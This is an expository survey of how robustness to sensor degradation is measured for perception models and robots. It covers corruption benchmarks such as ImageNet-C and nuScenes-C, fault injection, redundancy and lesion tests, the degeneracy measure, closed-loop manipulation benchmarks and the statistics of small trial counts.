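A robot needs an estimate of how much fog degrades its perception to slow down by the right amount. Measurements made in real fog are hard to compare with those made in clear weather, because fog varies from day to day and traffic changes with the weather. Researchers therefore usually start with clean recordings for which they know the correct answers. They degrade copies in controlled steps, run the same model on every version and compare the scores. Because the scenes are identical, any change in the score is due to the degradation.

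### Corruption error on ImageNet-C

This design became standard for image recognition after *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test called ImageNet-C. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This gives 75 degraded versions of each image. Networks should be trained only on clean images and then tested on the corrupted ones.

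Suppose that network *f* misclassifies a fraction *E*<sub>*s*,*c*</sub> of the images with corruption *c* at severity *s*. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The individual values for ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, were as follows.

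| Category | Corruption error of ResNet-50 (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic distortion 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

The 15 values average 76.9, slightly above the published mCE of 76.7 because the values in the table are rounded. ResNet-50 made roughly a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images. Better performance on clean images did not guarantee better performance on corrupted ones. SqueezeNet, a small network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but had an mCE of 104.4, worse than AlexNet's 100.

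### Absolute, relative and effective robustness

A low mean corruption error may only mean that a network is good at recognising images in general. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images, far fewer than AlexNet, so it started with a large advantage. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its corrupted one, then divides the result by the same difference for AlexNet.

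The two scores can disagree. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 80%. ResNet-50, with its average corruption error of 76.7%, would then misclassify 61.4% of the images. Its error rate would have risen by 37.5 percentage points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error would be about 103%. In the measured results, ResNets similarly made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but by the relative score they were no more robust, and possibly less.

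Later researchers have used other measures. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, and the relative drop divides this by clean accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's corrupted accuracy minus the corrupted accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy, based on the scores of many other models. The table applies these measures to two invented obstacle detectors. In this example, other detectors with 96% clean accuracy are assumed to average 78% under corruption, and those with 80% to average 58%.

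| Measure | Detector C | Detector D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 80% | C |
| Corrupted accuracy | 76% | 62% | C |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 18 points | D |
| Relative drop | 20.8% | 22.5% | C |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +4 points | D |

A delivery robot on a foggy pavement should use detector C, because it is right more often in fog. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether a new training method makes a model more robust than others with the same clean accuracy. A method that raises both clean and corrupted accuracy may have improved the model in general without adding any robustness beyond what those other models have.

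On ImageNet-C, the networks VGG-11 and ResNet-18 had mean corruption errors (mCEs) of 93.5 and 84.7, although they misclassified nearly the same share of clean images, 31.0% and 30.2%. A straight line relating clean error to mCE, fitted to all seven networks in the comparison, predicts mCEs of 88.8 and 87.9. ResNet-18 was therefore about 3 points more robust than expected from its clean accuracy, and VGG-11 was about 5 points less robust. These differences are rough because the line is based on only seven networks, and another set of reference models would change them.

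### Benchmarks with cameras and lidar

Tests of driving perception use the same design but can degrade each sensor separately, remove it, or disturb its position and timing relative to the others. Many start from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with a car carrying six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies 16 disturbances to the nuScenes camera and lidar data at three levels of severity. The following examples show how it defines those levels.

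| Disturbance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility in fog | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |
| Camera views lost | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Lidar beams lost | 8 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Angle between camera and lidar data wrong | By 1°, 20% of the time | By 2°, 40% of the time | By 3°, 60% of the time |
| Frozen frames | 20% of the time | 40% of the time | 60% of the time |

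Liu and colleagues found that good performance on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. Of the six object detectors they tested, Is-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0 out of 100, but kept only 62% of it on average under the disturbances. CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and kept 67%, so its average score on degraded data was higher, at about 49 compared with 46 for Is-Fusion.

The choice of measure mattered more for models that build maps of lanes and kerbs. Under the disturbances, MapTR kept 56% of its clean score of 62.5, while HIMap kept 50% of its 74.3. MapTR was more robust by that measure, but HIMap still had the higher average score under the disturbances, about 37 against 35. All the map models scored poorly under heavy degradation, with average scores in snow ranging from 19 to 24.

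Some of the best recent results come from RoboDistill, a detector that Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, tested on nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes dataset with 27 corruptions at five levels of severity. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, examined the complete loss of a sensor. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. The first five rows show averages over the five levels of nuScenes-C, and the last two show results on ordinary nuScenes data with one kind of sensor removed.

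| Disturbance | Detector | Clean mAP | Degraded mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | RoboDistill | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Snow | BEVFormer (cameras only) | 41.7 | 5.7 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned in space | RoboDistill | 70.5 | 68.2 |
| Camera and lidar out of step in time | RoboDistill | 70.5 | 59.9 |
| Lidar field of view reduced | RoboDistill | 70.5 | 47.3 |
| All cameras missing | BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 |
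| Lidar missing | BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 |

Timing errors have become less damaging. RoboFusion, the predecessor of RoboDistill, scored only 40.9 when its sensors were out of sync. The result with narrowed lidar is more troubling, because the cameras still worked perfectly. A version of RoboDistill that uses only cameras scores 53.3 on clean data, so ignoring the lidar would have given a better result than combining it with the cameras. The network did not use the overlap between the sensors in this test.

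Losing the whole lidar caused by far the largest drop. Essl and colleagues reduced this drop by training the later layers of BEVFusion on a shuffled mixture of cases with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras. Their network scored 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 without cameras and 20.0 without lidar. UniBEV did better with cameras alone, at 35.0, but worse with both sensors, at 64.2. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports a score of 70.6 without camera data, about as high as many detectors score with both sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found that degraded lidar data reduced the accuracy of every model tested more than degraded camera images did. Lidar is evidently the harder sensor to replace in these tests, which require models to locate each object in three dimensions.

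A designer can also learn from how a score falls as the disturbance grows. Essl and colleagues measured this with MultiCorrupt, which has three levels of severity, and the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on clean data. Its score fell to 63.4, 48.2 and 30.5 as the lidar lost more beams, and to 64.8, 59.8 and 34.5 as fog thickened in the camera images. A car using BEVFusion could detect objects fairly well up to the second level of fog but much less well at the third, so a rule that reduces speed in proportion to the fog would leave it driving too fast in the thickest fog.

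### Choosing which faults to inject

Benchmarks of this kind are a standardised form of fault injection. Engineers can also inject faults that suit a particular robot, but they have to choose which ones, because testing every combination is impossible. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues, for example, has 94 fault routines, each with four levels of severity. Testing every routine at every level takes 376 runs, and testing every pair at every combination of levels takes 69,936. If each run used an hour of recorded driving, the single faults would take 16 days, the pairs eight years and the sets of three nearly a thousand years.

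One approach is to inject faults as often as they happen in use. The results then estimate how often the model will fail on the road, provided the engineer knows the real rates. But most runs will contain mild, common faults, and a dangerous combination may never come up.

Possenti and colleagues describe DriveFI, a tool that instead searches for the faults that most affect a car's safety. Such a search can find a weakness in far fewer runs, but it doesn't show how often the weakness will matter. FADE, another tool in their review, injects several faults at once only when the same environmental condition could cause them all. Fog, for instance, would affect the camera and the lidar in the same run. This leaves out faults that coincide by chance, which is rare, and keeps those with a shared cause, which do the most to defeat redundancy.

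Realism also depends on how a tool produces each fault. Possenti and colleagues' routines reproduce a fault's symptom in the data, such as missing lidar points, without simulating its cause, such as a worn laser diode. This method is quick, works on existing recordings, and is adequate if the symptom is accurate. However, a real diode may fail in a pattern that nobody anticipated.

### Measuring redundancy in driving data

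In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) tried to measure redundancy itself, which none of these tests does. They studied cameras with overlapping views and cameras paired with lidar, treated several observations of the same object as redundant, and asked whether a detector would learn better without some of them.

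For overlapping cameras, they gave each view of an object a completeness score:

$$BCS = \frac{\text{area of the object's box inside the image}}{\text{area of the whole box}}$$

Suppose the front camera shows 90% of a parked van's box and the side camera shows 30%, so their scores differ by 0.6. If this difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the method deletes the van's label from the side camera's image and keeps the front camera's label. Lowering the threshold deletes more labels. Zhou and colleagues then trained YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on the reduced set. They measured mAP50, which counts a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

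On nuScenes-mini, a sample of 404 frames, deleting labels raised the score for three of the six overlapping camera pairs, from 66 to 70, from 64 to 67 and from 53 to 55. Scores for the other three pairs did not change. On the much larger Argoverse 2, the full set of 187,265 labels scored 64.0, and every reduced set scored lower. Deleting 4.1% of the labels lowered the score to 63.0, and deleting 8.6% lowered it to 60.4, although every object kept at least one label.

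Zhou and colleagues regard these losses as modest and conclude that designers can reduce redundancy with little harm to performance, but the larger experiment gives more reason for caution. The gains on so small a sample could be partly due to chance. The method may also be flawed, because the van is still visible in the side camera's image after its label is deleted, and the detector may learn to treat half-visible vans as background. That would fit with the fall in recall, the share of real objects the detector found, from 56.5% to 53.1% when Zhou and colleagues deleted the most labels.

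For cameras and lidar, they used a redundancy ratio:

$$RR = \frac{\text{objects found by fusion that lidar alone also finds}}{\text{all objects found by fusion}}$$

If a system with both sensors finds 20 objects and the lidar alone finds 15 of them, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio was highest for objects close to the car. Removing nearby lidar data had almost no effect on detection, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that leaving it out could save computing time.

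That advice is reasonable for preparing training data but would be dangerous for a moving car. All the sensors worked throughout the study, so it did not measure how useful a second observation is as a backup. A car has the least time to react to an object a few metres ahead, and the lidar data that look most superfluous in good weather are the data that would reveal that object if the camera failed. To measure this benefit, an experimenter would have to remove the overlap and then inject faults.

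### Being right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a model is consistently right. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested consistency with ImageNet-P, a companion to *ImageNet-C* made up of short sequences of nearly identical images, such as a picture that tilts a little further in each frame. They counted how often the network's answer changed from one frame to the next. A network that answers "dog, dog, cat, dog" changes its answer in two of the three transitions between frames. But a network that always answers "dog" gets a perfect stability score, so stability is useful only alongside accuracy.

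In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 general-purpose language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

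To see what the stricter requirement adds, take two models that are each right 97% of the time. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, so it gets 97% of questions right four times in a row. The second makes its mistakes at random, so it does so only

$$0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$$

of the time. The average score is the same for both. The difference is important for redundancy, because asking the second model three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%, whereas repetition would not help the first model at all. All five of the best models in the exam were right at least once in every family, which suggests that they had the necessary abilities and used them unreliably.

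An agent that perceives continuously needs this reliability more than a chatbot does. If a robot checks for obstacles 100 times along a street, and each check has an independent 97% chance of being right, it gets through only about 5% of its trips without a mistake.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues had chosen their original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed on them, so the 73% may not reflect the mistakes that models make in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) offers support from a different starting point. Its 2,876 visual questions range from reading text to following moving objects, and its design calls for establishing that people can solve them, regardless of how well models do. It also found consistent weaknesses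 in tasks that people find easy.

### Whether test scores predict performance in use

Synthetic corruption may not resemble real corruption. ImageNet-C adds fog as a cloud-like texture without accounting for distance, whereas real fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Liu and colleagues used physical simulators for fog and snow and matched the fog in the images to the fog in the lidar data, but they modeled snowflakes as opaque spheres. The severity levels of nuScenes-C do not correspond to any measured visibility or snowfall, so an operator cannot use a good score at level 3 to decide in what weather to keep a car off the road.

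Recordings made in real bad weather avoid this problem but lose the advantage of comparing identical scenes. Real recordings of other kinds of degradation are scarce. Possenti and colleagues note that public collections contain few examples of faults in a sensor's hardware, calibration or internal software, and hardly any of several faults together. Engineers therefore depend most on artificial faults in these cases, which are also the hardest to check against real data.

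A model can also score well because it was trained on the corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C and asked researchers who did so to disclose it. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope well with others. Song and colleagues trained RoboDistill's image encoder to restore pictures degraded with the same 27 types of corruption as nuScenes-C, although they describe those corruptions as unfamiliar conditions. On KITTI-C, a similar benchmark, this stage of training raised the score in rain from 56.8 to 86.8. The encoder learned about driving scenes and the test's corruptions at the same time, so the result does not show how it would handle a corruption it had not seen.

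Wang and Qin, whose system decides whether to keep, exclude or repair a thermal image, separated the two more carefully. They withheld several disturbances from the part that makes this decision, though some of these, such as rotation of the thermal image, still appeared in the training of other parts. They do not list camera blur for any stage, so it is the cleanest test of the eleven conditions.

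An average can hide the most important failures. RoboDistill's mean score over all 27 corruptions is about 66, more than nine-tenths of its clean score, but with a narrowed lidar view it keeps only two-thirds of that clean score. Many of the 27 are mild forms of noise that hardly affect it, and adding more of them to the benchmark would raise the average without making any car safer. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the real world, but the mCE gives all 15 of its corruptions the same weight. An operator in a foggy port would need different weights from one in a desert, and both should look at the worst result as well as the mean.

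Most benchmarks also apply one disturbance at a time, which makes redundant systems look robust. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, losing either camera views or most of the lidar's echoes had little effect, but losing both substantially lowered the detectors' scores. Each sensor had compensated for the other, so neither single test showed how much the detectors depended on having one good sensor. Six of the 16 disturbances in MSC-Bench are pairs of this kind, but they combine separate sensor faults and omit shared causes, such as a bent bracket or faulty clock, that would make several sensors wrong in the same way.

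## Testing robots that act on what they perceive

A benchmark made from recordings measures what a model perceives, but the recording stays the same whatever the model answers. Engineers therefore also need closed-loop tests, in which the robot acts on what it perceives and its actions change what it senses next. Two robots with the same perception score can perform very differently in such a test.

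### How errors grow or shrink

If the delivery robot misjudges its heading by 2 degrees, it drifts 3.5 centimetres sideways for every metre it drives. After 30 metres it is about a metre off course, which may put it in the road. If it checks its distance from the kerb once per metre and corrects half of the offset each time, the offset never exceeds 7 centimetres, even with the same heading error.

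*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, includes a clear case of compounding errors. One of the models tested, LingBot-VA, can predict future camera images as well as choose movements. When it received a real image only at the start of each task and then had to use its own predictions, the errors in each predicted image carried over into the next. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and from 98% to 22% on the longest tasks.

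A robot can also discover a perceptual error by moving. In *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (2021), a robot walks into a glass wall that its cameras missed. It detects the collision through proprioception, its sensing of its own body, including joint positions and acceleration. It adds the wall to its map within a fraction of a second, then plans a route around it. A test on the camera images alone would show that the robot missed the wall, but not that it could recover.

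### Measures for a closed loop

The basic measure is the success rate under a stated disturbance. A robot that rarely succeeds anyway has little to lose, so Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, count only the scenes that a robot can complete with every camera working. If it completes *N<sup>H</sup>* scenes in that condition, and still completes *N<sup>c</sup>* of them under fault *c*, its retained success is

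$$M_c = \frac{N^c}{N^H}$$

Researchers replay each scene from the same saved state and cut the cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the robot took in its successful run, so fast and slow robots lose camera input at comparable stages of the task.

Plotting a robot's success rate against the severity of the test conditions shows where it begins to fail. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the four-legged robot ANYmal on wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 centimetres high, with ten attempts at each height. The robot began to fail at 20 centimetres when its controller used only proprioception, but climbed reliably up to 30.5 centimetres when the controller also used a terrain map.

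Such a curve is most useful when severity is a physical quantity like height. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts its tasks into five levels by how well four models did on them. Those models' scores fall from level to level largely because the levels were defined by those scores, and an operator cannot use the levels to tell how far a camera may safely shift.

Detection time is the time between the start of a fault and the moment the robot's software recognises it. When the delivery robot brakes for a bollard, it has 0.45 metres to spare, and at full speed it covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. A monitor that takes half a second to detect a fault is too slow, however accurate it is. Engineers also have to report false alarms, because a monitor that always raises the alarm has a detection time of zero.

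The last measure is whether the robot recovers and finishes, stops safely, or fails. A success rate alone gives the same score to an arm that stops and an arm that knocks a glass off the table, so *RoboPRO* (2026) adds two measures of hazardous contact. ANYmal hesitated in front of steps higher than 32 centimetres because it had learned in training that they were at or beyond its limits. This counted as a failure in the experiment, but an owner would want the robot to hesitate there.

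### Robot arms under disturbance

*THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) changed the colour and size of objects, the lighting, the table, the background and the camera position in simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to a survey, *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), the benchmark generates 20,371 combinations of task and disturbance. Its successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 kinds of disturbance, with 200 trials for each pairing of task and disturbance.

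Morgan and colleagues compared ACT, a small model trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations, with π-0.5, a much larger model with broad earlier training. Visual disturbances lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points on average and π-0.5's by 8 to 10. Without disturbances, however, ACT succeeded more often than π-0.5, in 29% of one-arm trials compared with 21%, and in 45% of two-arm trials compared with 13%.

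ACT also did almost as well when the experimenters replaced its instruction with random words, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction. Fei and colleagues found stronger evidence of this in OpenVLA-OFT, another robot model. On one of four groups of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original. When the instruction named a different object, success dropped almost to zero because the arm tended to carry out the original task. A disturbance can therefore be harmless because the robot does not use the affected input.

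*LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 task variants, which *DIVA* (2026) breaks down by type. Fei and colleagues tested ten models and found that most were very sensitive to changes in geometry. The success rate of π-0, for example, fell from 94% to 16% when the camera moved and to 7% when the arm started in a different pose. The table shows success rates in per cent for a version of OpenVLA-OFT, the same model after training on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

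| Disturbance | Task variants | OpenVLA-OFT | After extra training | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1,599 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 1,537 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 1,076 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

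The extra training nearly solved the camera problem but hardly helped with the starting pose. MCF-Proto did much better with the starting pose because it expresses movements in a coordinate frame that depends on what it observes, instead of one fixed to the room.

A later model, *ΔWAM* (2026), raised the score for starting poses to 96.2%, but it reached only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. Its published total of 87.8% is inconsistent with these scores, because the mix of variants in the table would give at most about 83%, even if the model never failed under sensor noise. Either one of the figures is wrong or the evaluation used a different mix.

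Disturbances can also make each other worse. If moving the camera reduces a robot's success rate to 60% of the original and sensor noise reduces it to 80%, the two together would reduce it to 48% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested such pairs on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and the model consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent.

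*LIBERO-VPro* tested six models in about 196,000 simulated trials, disturbing the images while the arm was working. Hiding the target object in the images had surprisingly little effect, with average success rates between 81% and 93%. Hiding the gripper or the points of contact lowered them to between 16% and 72%. The models had evidently learned where targets usually are. When the target was elsewhere and a different object stood in its usual place, π-0.5 succeeded in 22% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 4%.

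Most of these tasks do not require a robot to look for missing information. *ActiveArena* (2026) includes tasks that do, such as finding a T-shirt whose size label the robot can read only after moving the shirts around.

### Losing sight on a physical robot

Outdoors, snow left ANYmal's terrain map empty, a shiny metal floor appeared as a trench, and overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles. Miki and colleagues had trained the controller in simulation with noisy, biased and missing map data, so that it learned when to rely on feedback from the legs instead. When the robot met a foam block that looked solid, it prepared to step up, then revised its internal estimate of the terrain once its foot sank in. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without a fall.

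ANYmal's two kinds of sensing were only partly redundant. With the map, the robot walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as with the controller that had only proprioception. Like the delivery robot's bumper, proprioception could replace sight at a lower speed.

*VB-Com* (2025) describes a humanoid robot with two controllers, one of which walks blind. The robot switches to the blind controller when faulty perception disrupts its walking, for example after it steps into a gap it did not detect. But a robot cannot rely on proprioception indefinitely. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) explains that slipping feet and small sensor biases make the estimated position drift until the controller becomes unstable. *Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (2026) responds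 to this problem by using outside sensing, while it works, to train a model of the robot's motion. The robot falls back on this model when outside sensing becomes unreliable.

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested how a physical two-armed robot handled short interruptions in its camera data. The robot attempted each of six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, five times. It plans its movements in batches, and the experimenters withheld all camera data from a random 10% of the batches.

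| Training | Successes with all sensors | Successes with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Dropping the input that the model relies on most | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Dropping a random input | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The ordinary model succeeded only one-seventh as often when it lost a tenth of the images. One reason is that interruptions accumulate over a task. If a task takes 20 batches, the chance of getting through it without interruption is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. Shikada and colleagues also saw the arms jump abruptly during the interrupted trials, which may have spoiled movements that were going well.

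Randomly dropping inputs during training led to poor performance even when every sensor worked, so training with missing sensors can do harm. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing which input to drop, because the more successful method also rewarded the model for spreading its attention evenly across its inputs.

### The lesion test for redundancy

A lesion test disables each channel in turn, then each pair, and checks whether the result still holds. For the delivery robot's five sensors, this takes five single tests and ten paired tests. The paired tests are necessary because single tests alone are ambiguous.

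| Without A | Without B | Without both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Each can replace the other |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | A has no backup |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The robot needs both |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The robot uses neither, or a third channel is enough |

Ay and Krakauer (2006) make a similar distinction for biological networks. They measure both how much a component contributes to the network's function and how much removing it changes the network. Removing a component that contributes nothing has little effect, even if the network has no backup for it.

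Jiang and colleagues disabled the wrist camera, the two base cameras, or all three on simulated kitchen robots. The table shows how much of their success in pick-and-place tasks the robots retained when the cameras failed 30% of the way through. Their proposed method, MINT, trains a model with missing cameras and gives it predicted images as long as these pass a set of reliability checks.

| Model | Wrist camera lost | Base cameras lost | All cameras lost |
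|---|---|---|---|
| π-0.5 | 5.9% | 23.9% | 0% |
| π-0.5 with MINT | 2.7% | 57.4% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 16.3% | 16.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 42.3% | 62.2% | 5.3% |

The original models had very little redundancy despite having three cameras. With MINT, the cameras could partly substitute for one another on GR00T N1.5, but the wrist camera remained almost indispensable on π-0.5.

How the experimenter disables a channel also affects the result. A black image can disrupt the model's behavior, and a stale image can be worse. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π-0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials on average without its fixed outside camera, but in only 21% when that camera supplied old images. A lesion test should therefore include frozen and delayed data as well as missing data.

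The answer also depends on which result is measured. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss a simulated elbow with two muscles and a small network of spinal neurons. Without feedback from its tendons, the elbow could still move smoothly over a smaller range, but it lost the three-part pattern of muscle activity characteristic of fast movements.

### The degeneracy measure

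A lesion test gives separate results for each combination of channels. Tononi and colleagues proposed a single number for the overlap among the elements of a network. In the notation of Paclet and Duprat, it is

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\big\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\big\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\Big]$$

*X* is the set of all *n* elements, *O* is the output, and *X<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the *j*-th group of *k* elements. *MI<sup>P</sup>* is the mutual information between a group and the output while the experimenter injects random noise into that group. The angle brackets denote the average over all groups of size *k*. For each group size, the formula takes the average influence of a group on the output and subtracts the group's proportional share of the whole system's influence. It then adds up these differences.

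The noise is necessary because mutual information has no direction. A robot's camera image affects its wheels, and the movement of the wheels changes the image. If the experimenter injects noise into the camera channel and the wheels respond, the influence must run from the camera to the wheels.

Suppose the delivery robot has three obstacle detectors, any of which can stop it. The noise switches the detectors in a group on or off with equal probability, while detectors outside the group stay off.

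| Detectors receiving noise | Information about stopping | Proportional share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 2 | 0.81 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 3 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits | 0 bits |

The total is 1.27 bits. If each detector controlled a separate function of its own, the score would be zero.

The example also shows a weakness in using the score to judge sensors. The score is 1.27 bits whether the three detectors are identical cameras or a camera, a lidar and a bumper, because it depends only on how they influence the robot. Paclet and Duprat expect fully interchangeable elements to score low, which does not happen here. But they argue that a single context cannot separate copies from different mechanisms, and that the experimenter has to change the conditions until the mechanisms diverge. Turning off the light would be enough for these three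 detectors.

Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, found another problem when they combined the measure with lesions. Cutting connections in networks of ten on-off nodes raised the degeneracy score, apparently because isolated nodes never changed state. When they made every node flip occasionally at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. A frozen sensor could distort a robot's score in the same way.

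Researchers have applied the measure to models of nerve cells and genes, but apparently nobody has computed it for a working robot. *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design* (2011) judged a team of cooperating robots to have high redundancy and little degeneracy, but only by inspecting their components. Paclet and Duprat propose calculating the measure for simulated limbs but report no values. Five channels form 31 possible groups, each of which would need many runs with noise, so a lesion test of single channels and pairs is a more practical start.

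### What twenty trials can show

Trials on physical robots are slow, so many experiments have very few of them. Suppose robot A succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and robot B in 14 of 20. The difference between their success rates, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.9 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.7, is 20 percentage points. Its approximate 95% interval, with *n* trials for each robot, is

$$(p_A - p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

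which gives 20 ± 24, or about −4 to +44 points. The data fit a large advantage for A and a slight advantage for B. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, each robot would need about 60 trials for an 80% chance of showing a difference at this level of confidence.

By the same formula, the main result of Shikada and colleagues is well supported. Under interruptions, the success rates were 15 in 30 and 2 in 30, a difference of 43 percentage points with an interval from 23 to 63. The evidence from their single-task trials is much weaker. With all sensors working, the ordinary model closed the zipper in three of five trials and the retrained one in none, but two equally good models would differ that much about one time in six.

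Even a robot that succeeds in ten trials out of ten could have a true success rate as low as 74%. All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but ten trials on one afternoon share the same lighting, calibration and wear. Experimenters can learn more from a small number of trials by testing every robot on the same arrangements of objects, so that an unusually hard arrangement counts against all of them. *ActiveArena* does this with 20 arrangements per task.

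### From simulation to hardware

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the results may not hold on physical robots. *THE COLOSSEUM* reported close agreement between its simulated and physical tests. Morgan and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they tested ACT on a physical arm, running 20 trials of each combination of five tasks and seven conditions. The simulated and physical success rates had an *R*² of 0.49, so a straight-line fit explained about half of the variation. The fit also showed simulation overestimating success, with a 50% success rate on the physical arm corresponding to about 58% in simulation.

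The simulation was better at predicting the effect of a disturbance. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the undisturbed rate, the simulated and physical results differed by 12.3 points on average. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because a success rate near 50% from 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points. The comparison covered only one model and did not include moving the camera, one of the most damaging disturbances in *LIBERO-Plus*.

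The 200 physical trials in *LIBERO-VPro* suggest that simulation can understate the harm from a lost sensor. Without its outside camera, π-0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials on one task and one of ten on another, compared with 43% in simulation. The physical tasks differed from the simulated ones, though, so hardware alone does not explain the gap. When the outside camera instead lagged by one planning cycle, π-0.5 fell from ten successes to two at picking up and placing an object, but still succeeded every time at a shorter task of moving a box.

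The ranking of disturbances carries over only partly from simulation to physical robots. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that on physical arms, distracting objects reduced success the most and lighting the least. In simulation, lighting was also one of the milder disturbances for many models, but several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested performed well with added objects.

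*RoboDojo* (2026) pairs simulated tests with 18 physical tasks on three types of two-armed robot, and standardises the equipment and lighting so that other laboratories can repeat them. It lists contact between objects, perception noise and inaccurate movement among the conditions that are hard to simulate. The simulator that Morgan and colleagues used treats objects as rigid and simplifies friction and force feedback. Touch and force sensing help most with soft or slippery objects, so a simulated lesion test may well underestimate how much a robot gains from them.

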